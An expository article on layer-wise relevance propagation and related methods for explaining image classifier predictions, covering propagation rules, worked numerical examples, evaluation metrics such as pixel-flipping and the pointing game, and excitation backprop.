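# Alternatives to layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining image classifiers

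## How layer-wise relevance propagation shares out a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "rooster" or "tiger cat". LRP starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. The share of a pixel, or of any neuron on the way, is its relevance, and the relevances of all pixels form a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method.

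A propagation rule is the formula that splits a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it, and there is no single correct rule. Researchers have proposed rules that count contributing neurons instead of weighing them, drop contributors below a threshold, or weigh contributors by a different measure. The choice of method substantially affects the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

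### From pixels to a class score

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron holds one number, its activation, which depends on the activations in the layer below:

a_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j)

Here a_i is the activation of lower neuron i, w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j, and b_j is the bias of neuron j. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The function max(0, ·), which turns negative sums into zero, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The product z_ij = a_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. It is positive if i raises j's activation and negative if i lowers it.

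In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through the 2010s, each neuron in the lower layers receives input from only a small patch of the picture. Pooling layers in between shrink the result, often by keeping the largest activation in each neighbourhood. The top layers are usually fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the typical example of VGG-16, which has 16 layers and 138 million weights and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one 224 by 224 pixel picture. That is too many numbers for a person to work out from them why the network predicted "rooster".

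A heatmap is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the score. A gradient instead measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed a little. The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ_i w_i x_i + b. Pixel i contributes w_i x_i, which depends on the picture, but its gradient is w_i for every picture, even one in which the pixel is blank.

LRP can start from any class. It usually starts from the raw score of the highest-scoring class, taken before softmax, the final step that converts scores to probabilities. It can also start from the score for "dog" in a picture that the network labelled "cat", to show which pixels contributed positively to that score.

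### The basic rule and conservation

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints rather than by one formula. An upper neuron divides its relevance into messages to the neurons that feed it, and these messages must add up to its relevance. A lower neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above. Total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so the pixel relevances sum to the class score.

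The simplest rule that meets the constraints divides relevance in proportion to contribution:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) R_j

The denominator sums over all neurons k that feed neuron j, and the outer sum runs over all neurons j that neuron i feeds.

An upper neuron with relevance 8 might receive contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 from the four neurons feeding it. These sum to 8, so the basic rule assigns the four neurons 6/8, 3/8, 1/8 and −2/8 of the relevance, or 6, 3, 1 and −2. The negative share marks evidence against the class. The shares equal the contributions here only because the relevance equals the sum of the contributions. With a relevance of 4, the shares would be 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.

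This rule is not the only one that conserves relevance. An equal split into four shares of 2 would also conserve it, as would winner-take-all, which passes all 8 units to the largest contributor. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier, dividing its score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up correctly, but they all have the same sign as the score, so every input appears to support the prediction. They reject that as unrealistic for most classification problems. Their definition still allows many methods, including some that their inventors present as alternatives to LRP.

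The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. If the fourth contribution in the example changes from −2 to −9.9, the sum drops to 0.1. If the neuron still has relevance 8, the rule multiplies every contribution by 80, and the shares become 480, 240, 80 and −792. These still add up to 8, so conservation does not prevent huge positive and negative shares from dominating the heatmap.

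A neuron whose inputs sum to almost nothing can still have a large relevance because of its bias. Suppose the inputs to an output neuron sum to 0.1 and its bias is 7.9. Its activation is then 8, and so is its relevance. Papers differ on whether to include the bias in the denominator when sharing out this relevance. The formula that Bach and colleagues give for neural networks includes it, so the four neurons below receive 6, 3, 1 and −9.9, and 7.9 is assigned to the bias. Only the fraction 1 − b_j/z_j of the relevance reaches those neurons, where z_j is the full sum with the bias, so relevance is no longer exactly conserved among the neurons. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) leaves the bias out of the denominator. All the relevance then reaches the neurons below, but each neuron's contribution is multiplied by 8/0.1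 = 80.

### Epsilon, z-plus, alpha-beta and gamma

The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator, so that the division can never be by zero:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / (Σ_k z_kj + ε · sign(Σ_k z_kj)) ) R_j

With ε = 8, an unrealistic value that keeps the arithmetic easy, the shares in the example halve to 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and the other 4 units of relevance are lost. A neuron loses the largest fraction of its relevance when the contributions to it nearly cancel. The chapter by Samek and colleagues describes the effect as sparsification, since the relevance of neurons with a weak net input shrinks towards zero, much as it would under a soft threshold.

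The z-plus rule drops the negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ ) R_j

where z_ij⁺ is z_ij if that is positive and zero otherwise. The positive contributions in the example sum to 10, and the shares are 4.8, 2.4, 0.8 and 0. Nothing can cancel in the denominator. The cost is that evidence against the class vanishes from the heatmap.

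The alpha-beta rule keeps both kinds of evidence but normalises them separately:

R_i = Σ_j ( α z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ) R_j, with α − β = 1

where z_ij⁻ is the negative part of the contribution. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is β = 1 here.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives back z-plus. With α = 2 and β = 1, the positive contributors share 16 units and the negative ones share −8, so the result is 9.6, 4.8, 1.6 and −8. The last figure looks odd next to a contribution of −2, and the oddity is built in. Whatever negative contributions exist have to share −8 among them. A lone contribution of −0.01 would also receive −8. If there were none at all, there would be nothing to balance the 16 positive units and conservation would fail.

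The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic rule and z-plus. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ in both numerator and denominator and leaves negative weights unchanged. ReLU activations are never negative, so above the pixel layer any nonzero contribution has the same sign as its weight. With γ = 1, the contributions 6, 3, 1 and −2 count as 12, 6, 2 and −2, and the shares are 5.33, 2.67, 0.89 and −0.89. At γ = 0 the rule is the basic one, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus.

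| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| Epsilon, ε = 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Z-plus | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 1.6 | −8 | 8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 0.89 | −0.89 | 8 |

Most of these rules have a theoretical justification as well as a practical one. Deep Taylor decomposition, a framework from 2017, treats the relevance of each upper neuron as a function of the activations below it and approximates that function with a first-order Taylor expansion around a reference point. Each choice of reference point yields a rule. The chapter by Samek and colleagues explains that the basic rule corresponds to a reference point at the origin, where all activations are zero. They say irrelevant factors enter the heatmap because this point is usually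 far from the actual image. The epsilon rule corresponds to a somewhat closer point, on the line between the origin and the actual activations. Gamma and z-plus also fit the framework. Alpha-beta does not fit when β is nonzero, so only practical experience supports its separate budget for negative evidence.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the same heatmap as a much simpler method, which multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. To prove this, we show layer by layer that R_i = a_i g_i for every activation a_i, where R_i is the activation's relevance and g_i is the gradient of the class score with respect to a_i.

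At the output, relevance equals the score and the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds for an upper layer, R_j = a_j g_j. If neuron j is active, its activation is the sum of its contributions, a_j = Σ_k z_kj, and the denominator of the basic rule cancels against it:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / a_j ) a_j g_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j

An inactive neuron j passes on neither relevance nor gradient, so it drops out of the sum. By the chain rule, the remaining terms of Σ_j w_ij g_j add up to g_i, so R_i = a_i g_i. This also holds through max-pooling layers, because the gradient and the usual LRP treatment both send everything to the largest input. At the input layer, the relevance of pixel p is therefore x_p · ∂f/∂x_p.

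The cancellation also gets rid of the division. Instead of relevance one can pass down the ratio q_i = R_i / a_i, which follows the rule

q_i = Σ_j w_ij ( a_j / z_j ) q_j

with z_j for the total input to neuron j. For ReLU the factor a_j / z_j is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, and multiplying q by the activation at the end recovers the relevance. Near-zero denominators are thus harmless as long as the relevance of a neuron shrinks along with its input. They do damage when something breaks that link, such as a bias outside the denominator or a different rule in the layer above. The same formula shows why the equivalence belongs to ReLU. For another activation function, such as tanh, the factor is tanh(z_j)/z_j, the slope of a line from the origin to the point on the curve, and the gradient uses the slope of the curve at that point instead.

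If the denominator of the propagation rule includes the biases, the heatmap still equals gradient times input, but the pixel relevances no longer add up to the score because part of it is assigned to the biases. Leaving the biases out makes the relevances add up, but the heatmap then no longer equals gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey state the equivalence only for bias-free networks, and add that it also fails when different layers use different rules. Each bias can be treated as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. The network then formally has no biases, and their relevance collects at the extra input, which shows how much of the score the image does not account for.

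The basic rule has the same defects as gradients. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical pictures, an effect called gradient shattering, which makes the heatmaps speckled. A pixel with value zero gets no relevance, even if its darkness matters a lot to the class. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network.

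### Scoring a heatmap

To compare rules one needs a measure of quality, and the common ones capture different things: faithfulness, localisation and spread.

Faithfulness is how well a heatmap predicts what happens to the output when pixels change. The standard test is pixel-flipping. One ranks the pixels by relevance, destroys them in that order, and records how fast the class score falls. Bach and colleagues flipped single black-and-white pixels. Samek and colleagues extended the test in 2015 to colour photographs by replacing blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values. They summarise the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

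AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the picture after k steps, L is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all pictures. If a score of 8 falls to 5 after one step and to 3 after two, the AOPC is (0 + 3 + 5)/3, or about 2.7. Higher is better.

That 2015 test used 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets. It destroyed 100 blocks per picture, 15.7% of the picture's area, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. LRP scored higher than plain gradients and deconvolution, an older method of projecting activations back to the image. The epsilon rule scored slightly higher than alpha-beta, though neither was tuned. On one dataset, SUN397, the gradient heatmaps did worse than a random order of blocks.

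A variant of the test also destroys the least relevant pixels first, which should lower the score only slowly if the heatmap is good. The area between perturbation curves (ABPC) is the area under this least-relevant-first curve minus the area under the most-relevant-first curve. A weakness of both AOPC and ABPC is that part of the drop in the score may occur because a picture full of random blocks resembles nothing in the training data. Results also depend on what replaces the destroyed pixels, such as noise, a blurred copy or the mean colour, and on the scale of the network's scores, so AOPC values from different experiments are not comparable.

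Localisation is how much of the relevance falls on the object that the class names. Relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the object's outline divided by the relevance in the whole picture. The pointing game is coarser. Its score is the share of heatmaps whose most relevant pixel lies on the object, often with a small tolerance, so a method can get a top score even if its heatmaps are wrong everywhere except at their peaks. Measuring localisation also assumes that the network used the object. Samek and colleagues remark that a heatmap is not a segmentation mask, and if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, its heatmap should highlight the water.

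Spread is how many pixels share the relevance. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is 0 if all pixels have the same relevance and approaches 1 if one pixel has everything. For n absolute relevances in ascending order, v_1 to v_n, it is

G = Σ_k (2k − n − 1) v_k / ( n Σ_k v_k )

The z-plus shares in the example, 4.8, 2.4, 0.8 and 0, have a Gini index of 0.5. The basic shares, 6, 3, 1 and −2, have an index of 0.33, and winner-take-all has 0.75, the maximum for four values. Entropy, unlike the Gini index, falls as relevance becomes more concentrated. It is −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is each absolute relevance divided by the sum of the absolute relevances. An equal split among four gives 2 bits, the basic rule 1.73, z-plus 1.30 and winner-take-all 0.

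Samek and colleagues used image entropy and the size of the compressed heatmap file as auxiliary measures because they held that a heatmap should highlight only the relevant parts. On ImageNet photographs, LRP heatmaps averaged 154 kilobytes in PNG format, against 164 for deconvolution and 177 for gradients. But low spread alone does not make a heatmap good, since a rule that put all relevance on one random pixel would have the best possible Gini index without explaining anything.

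### Different rules in different layers

The first papers on LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Practitioners later began mixing rules, mostly because the heatmaps looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues tested the mixture quantitatively in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019). Their composite uses the epsilon rule with a small ε, or the basic rule, in the fully connected layers at the top, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. It can also use the flat rule, which splits relevance equally, in the layer next to the pixels.

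The rules are applied in this order because they have different weaknesses. The basic and epsilon rules distinguish between classes but become noisy when applied through many layers. Alpha-beta gives smooth heatmaps, but when used in every layer it produces much the same heatmap for every class. Using the basic rule in the few layers near the output identifies the features that belong to the class, and alpha-beta can then trace those features to the pixels without the noise. The chapter by Samek and colleagues gives similar advice and lists gamma as another option for the convolutional layers. Sarpong and Commey place gamma in the upper layers instead, which is hard to reconcile with the chapter.

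Kohlbrenner and colleagues used VGG-16 with the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet, each labelled with one class, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, with about 10,000 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007. The PASCAL pictures often contain several objects of different classes, so they gave some 15,000 pairs of picture and class. Both datasets supply a rectangular box around each object. The team measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box, which is relevance mass accuracy with a box in place of an outline. A high share is easier to reach when the box is large, so they also computed a weighted version that multiplies the share by the picture's area divided by the box's area. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over the picture scores 1 on the weighted version.

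The researchers first checked that the networks relied on the objects. They covered either each object's bounding box or everything outside it with the mean colour, and covering the box lowered the class score more, especially for small objects. Without this check, a high localisation score would have been weak evidence that the explanation was accurate.

| Method | VOC, weighted | VOC, share in box | ImageNet, weighted | ImageNet, share in box, small objects | ImageNet, share in box, all |
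|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat at input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.397 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.347 | 0.690 |
| Basic rule throughout | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.312 | 0.710 |
| Z-plus throughout | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.306 | 0.699 |
| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.128 | 0.547 |

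Small objects are those whose box covers at most a quarter of the picture. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient method.

On PASCAL VOC, the composite clearly performs best. Z-plus throughout does worst of the LRP variants there, as expected of a rule that highlights every object in a crowded picture regardless of class. On ImageNet, with one labelled class per picture and a deeper network, the basic rule ranks last, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to gradient shattering. Composites are not always better, though. Over all ImageNet pictures, the composite with α = 1 puts 69.0% of positive relevance in the box, slightly less than z-plus throughout (69.9%) and guided backpropagation (71.0%). Its advantage is on small objects, which the weighted score is designed to emphasize. Using the flat rule at the input had mixed results on PASCAL VOC, raising the weighted score from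 2.475 to 2.716 with α = 2 but lowering it from 2.664 to 2.598 with α = 1.

A new propagation rule should still have to beat the composite, because LRP's own developers have moved away from using z-plus or the basic rule in every layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues provide a baseline for localisation on two convolutional networks. They did no pixel-flipping, so the baseline for faithfulness has to come from elsewhere.

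### Transformers and other architectures

LRP depends on the structure of the network, so every new type of layer needs a rule. For years this limited it to convolutional and recurrent networks. Transformers, now widely used for both image recognition and language, contain attention layers, which multiply a set of values by attention weights that determine how much each value counts. Both the values and the attention weights depend on the input, but LRP's basic rule assumes a fixed weight and doesn't specify how to divide relevance between them. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the two and adds a rule for the softmax inside the attention layer. However, its software needs a modified copy of each supported model.

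Lee and Millan Arias (2025) avoid the copies in *Always Keep Your Promises* with DynamicLRP, a program that attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP uses the same graph. However, the graph stores only the values needed for gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software does not keep a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, continues down the graph until it reaches an operation from which it can reconstruct the missing values, and then carries out the postponed division.

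The program's rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models. The models included the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2, a vision transformer, several language models, and Mamba, which uses neither convolution nor attention as its main component. Coverage lets relevance flow through the network but doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on only four of the models, two of which were image models.

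On the vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both reached an ABPC of 1.46, while gradient times input scored about zero, no better than chance. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit, an established LRP library, scored 1.69. DynamicLRP's lead came from the half of the test that starts with the least relevant pixels. Zennit was slightly ahead in the half that starts with the most relevant ones. The paper's text and table captions differ on which network was tested on ImageNette and which on CIFAR-10, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing methods on the same network.

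For the vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias used gamma with γ = 130 in the convolutional layer that reads the pixels and γ = 0.001 in the linear layers above it. With γ = 130, the rule is almost the same as z-plus, and in the four-neuron example it gives 4.81, 2.40, 0.80 and −0.01. With γ = 0.001, it is practically the basic rule. The score of 1.46 therefore belongs to another composite, which assigns rules to layers in nearly the same way as the one Kohlbrenner and colleagues had tested on convolutional networks six years earlier.

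## Counting paths instead of weighing contributions

The simplest way to divide a neuron's relevance is to give every input the same share. If n_j neurons feed upper neuron j, then

R_i = Σ_j ( 1 / n_j ) R_j

where the sum runs over the upper neurons that neuron i feeds. This is the flat rule, which composites can use next to the pixels. Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtain it by setting every contribution in the basic rule to 1. In the four-neuron example, with contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −2 and a relevance of 8, each neuron receives 2. The neuron that lowered the activation gets as much as the one that raised it most.

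The idea came from an older type of image classifier. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) compared a convolutional network with a classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise a picture by statistics of many small patches. A patch's description compresses its pixels, so it's generally unclear how much each pixel contributed. Earlier work on LRP had therefore spread a patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. The 2016 paper made this workaround an option for neural networks. One chooses a cut-off layer, applies an ordinary propagation rule above it and splits relevance equally below it. Below the cut-off, where a neuron's relevance goes depends only on its receptive field, the part of the picture it is connected to.

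### Two layers of equal shares

Suppose a row of pixels feeds a convolutional layer whose neurons each read three neighbouring pixels, and a second layer of the same kind sits on top. One neuron in the second layer has relevance 9. It passes 3 to each of the three neurons below, and each of those passes 1 to each of its three pixels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
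| From the left neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From the middle neuron | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| From the right neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom row also gives the number of paths from each pixel to the top neuron. Each path carries a fraction of the relevance equal to the product of the fractions 1/n along it, here 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. If all neurons within a layer have the same number of inputs, all paths carry the same amount, so a pixel's relevance is proportional to its number of paths.

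With a third layer, the seven input pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 of the 27 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so with two layers of 3 by 3 filters the central pixel has 9 of the 81 paths and each corner pixel has 1. With more layers, the counts approach a bell curve. For L layers of width 3, the receptive field is 2L + 1 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the counts is √(2L/3). With twelve layers, the receptive field is 25 pixels wide, but more than three quarters of the relevance lies within three pixels of the centre.

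This calculation uses no activations or weights, so the blob has the same shape whether the neuron responded to a rooster's comb or to a patch of sky. All the heatmap's information about a particular picture comes from the layers above the cut-off, and the equal shares below it only blur the result.

### Why the flat rule stays near the input

In a fully connected layer, an equal split gives every lower neuron the same relevance. Bach and colleagues point out that this makes the heatmap uniform and meaningless. A single such layer near the output would erase all information about location. Near the input, where the filters are small, an equal split reduces precision only somewhat.

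An equal split also has the advantage of treating black and white pixels alike, whereas the basic rule gives no relevance to a pixel with value zero. The equal split's denominator is a count, so it is never close to zero.

Equal shares can also make different networks easier to compare. In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) studied four networks that estimate age and gender from photographs of faces. The filters in the networks' bottom layers range from 2 to 11 pixels wide, which would give the heatmaps different levels of detail. The researchers split relevance equally in some of the lower layers so that all the heatmaps had a similar level of detail. They used the alpha-beta rule in the other convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the fully connected ones.

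The height of the cut-off sets the heatmap's resolution. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show this for VGG-16 and the class "tiger cat", in a picture of a cat and a dog. Without the flat rule, the heatmap highlights the cat's fur pattern. With the flat rule in all convolutional and pooling layers, it highlights the cat's general region. This coarse heatmap can also show negative relevance, but it closely resembles the result of class activation mapping (CAM), which enlarges a map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the picture.

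Bach and colleagues argue from examples that coarse heatmaps show which region the classifier relied on, and fine ones show which details. In one picture of a dog in the snow, the Fisher vector classifier reacted to black pebbles that looked like eyes.

Using the flat rule only at the input brought little measured benefit. In tests by Kohlbrenner and colleagues on ImageNet with VGG-16 and α = 1, it changed the composite's weighted localisation score from 1.7044 to 1.7043. On PASCAL VOC with CaffeNet, the effect was larger, but its direction depended on α. Filter size may explain why the effect was so much larger with CaffeNet. An equal split moves relevance by at most one pixel in VGG-16, whose first layer has 3-pixel filters, but by up to five in CaffeNet, whose filters are 11 pixels wide.

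The flat rule has no derivation from deep Taylor decomposition. The chapter by Samek and colleagues lists a related rule that does, the w² rule:

R_i = Σ_j ( w_ij² / Σ_k w_kj² ) R_j

It depends on the trained weights but not on the activations. Bach and colleagues suggest it as a possible substitute in fully connected layers, where equal shares fail.

### From weighing to equal shares by way of epsilon

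A variant of the epsilon rule connects the basic rule to the flat rule. The usual epsilon rule adds a constant to the denominator only, so some relevance disappears. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, also add an equal part of that constant to each numerator:

R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij + (b_j + ε s_j)/N ) / ( Σ_k z_kj + b_j + ε s_j ) · R_j

Here N is the number of lower neurons, b_j is the bias, and s_j is 1 or −1 depending on the sign of neuron j's value. The numerators now add up to the denominator, so no relevance is lost.

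With a bias of zero and ε = 8, each contribution in the example increases by 2, from 6, 3, 1 and −2 to 8, 5, 3 and 0. The denominator is 16, so the shares are half of those numbers. As ε grows, the equal parts of ε outweigh the contributions, and every share approaches 8/4 = 2.

| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (ε = 0) | 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
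| ε = 8, also in numerators | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 8 |
| ε = 792, also in numerators | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 8 |
| ε = 792, denominator only | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Arras and colleagues mention the limit of equal shares but do not use it. They set ε to 0.01 for networks that sort newsgroup posts by topic. Even with ε this small, their formula involves some equal sharing, because it divides the bias evenly among the inputs. In the earlier example with contributions of 6, 3, 1 and −9.9 and a bias of 7.9, each input receives an extra 1.975. Ignoring ε, the shares are 7.975, 4.975, 2.975 and −7.925. They add up to 8 without the eighty-fold magnification that results from leaving the bias out of the denominator. However, every input gets credit for a constant that none of them produced.

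### Counting only the contributors that pass a test

The flat rule counts every connection. One can instead count only the contributors that pass a test and divide the relevance equally among them. The table below shows the shares that three such tests give in the four-neuron example, with the Gini index in the last column.

| Who receives a share | Contribution 6 | Contribution 3 | Contribution 1 | Contribution −2 | Gini index |
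|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input (flat rule) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Positive contributors | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Contributors above 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Largest contributor only | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Z-plus, for comparison | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Applying a test like this in every layer restricts the count to paths on which every step passes. The heatmap then depends on the image again, because the activations determine which paths remain. Winner-take-all, already the usual rule for max-pooling layers, leaves a single path from each starting neuron. CNN Fixations, the subject of the next section, also selects contributors in this way.

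Counting the contributors above 2 spreads relevance as evenly as z-plus, as measured by the Gini index, but the two rules respond differently to small changes. If the contribution of 3 falls to 1.9, z-plus reduces its share from 2.4 to 1.71, while the counting rule reduces it from 4 to 0 and doubles the share of the largest contributor. If the cut-off is lowered to 0, so that all positive contributors count, a contribution of 0.01 gets the same share as a contribution of 6, and many neurons with negligible contributions can together receive most of the relevance.

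### Excitation backprop: counting the visits of a random walker

Counting does not have to discard the size of the contributions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, imagine a walker that starts at the output neuron of the chosen class and moves down one layer at a time. At each neuron it chooses its next step at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive contributions:

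p(i | j) = a_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k a_k w_kj⁺

where w_ij⁺ is the weight if positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's score is the expected number of times the walker visits it. Since the walker only moves down, it visits each neuron at most once, and the expected number of visits is simply the probability of a visit.

Zhang and colleagues modeled their method on Selective Tuning, a theory of human visual attention in which the strongest neurons in each layer win a competition. Selective Tuning chooses the winners deterministically, so its maps contain only zeros and ones. Zhang and colleagues made the competition random to get graded maps.

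In the four-neuron example, the positive contributions are 6, 3 and 1, so the walker moves to those neurons with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It never moves to the neuron with the negative contribution. Suppose neuron p, one layer further down, supplies half of the positive input to the first neuron, none to the second and all to the third. The walker reaches p through the first neuron with probability 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3 and through the third with probability 0.1 · 1 = 0.1, so p's score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

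Z-plus gives the same result up to scale. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a_i w_ij⁺ is the positive contribution z_ij⁺, and the step probabilities equal the fractions z-plus uses to divide relevance. Multiplying the probabilities by the starting relevance of 8 gives 4.8, 2.4 and 0.8 in the first layer and 3.2 for p, as z-plus does. Kohlbrenner and colleagues therefore describe excitation backprop as a rediscovery of the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.

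The flat rule also describes a walker that chooses uniformly among all connections. Its probabilities of ending at each of the five pixels are the path counts 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 divided by 9. Counting paths therefore differs from weighing contributions in the step probabilities, and one can count visits under either rule.

There is no need to simulate any walks. The theory of Markov chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current position, gives the expected visits as a matrix:

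N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Q contains the step probabilities between all neurons except those in the bottom layer, where the walk ends. The entry of N for neurons s and t is the expected number of visits to t by a walker that starts at s. In practice Zhang and colleagues avoid this huge matrix and work through the layers one by one. For each layer, the program:

1. sets the negative weights to zero;
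2. runs the layer forwards to get the total positive input of each upper neuron;
3. divides each upper neuron's probability by that total;
4. sends the results backwards through the same weights;
5. multiplies them by the lower neurons' activations.

The walk stops before it reaches the pixels because networks usually receive pixel values with the average subtracted. Some of these values are negative, so the formula would no longer give probabilities. The heatmap is the sum over all channels of an intermediate layer, enlarged to the size of the picture.

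### The contrastive version

Like z-plus, the walker can highlight every object in a crowded picture. In one example with a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a "non-elephant" output neuron, which has the elephant neuron's weights with the signs reversed. They subtract its map from the elephant map, so that neurons common to both cancel out, and set negative values to zero.

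In the four-neuron example, the reversed neuron has contributions of −6, −3, −1 and 2, so its walker must move to the fourth neuron. Subtracting the two sets of probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −1, or 4.8, 2.4, 0.8 and −8 when multiplied by 8. These are the shares of an alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 1. They add up to 0 instead of 8, so the contrastive version does not conserve relevance at the top layer. Below that layer, it passes the signed values down using the z-plus rule. Expected visits depend linearly on where the walker starts, so one backward pass through the lower layers is enough for both maps.

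Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with the pointing game on 4,952 pictures from PASCAL VOC and 40,137 from COCO, a dataset of crowded everyday scenes with 80 types of object. Points within 15 pixels of the object also counted as hits. They separately tested harder cases, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other type of object is present. The table gives the percentage of hits for GoogleNet, averaged over the object types.

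| Method | VOC, all | VOC, hard | COCO, all | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

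The plain walker is about as accurate as the gradient here, but it does clearly worse on the shallower network CNN-S, where it scores 52.9% on the hard VOC cases against the gradient's 59.8%. The contrastive version has the highest score on all three networks, though on CNN-S it leads the gradient by only 0.1 points for all VOC pictures. Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction.

The comparison with LRP is weak evidence about the propagation rules. Zhang and colleagues took the excitation maps from intermediate layers they had selected using separate pictures, whereas they computed the LRP maps down to the pixels and then blurred them. They also reported no LRP results for VGG-16, because the software of the time took about 30 seconds per map and COCO would have required over 950 hours.

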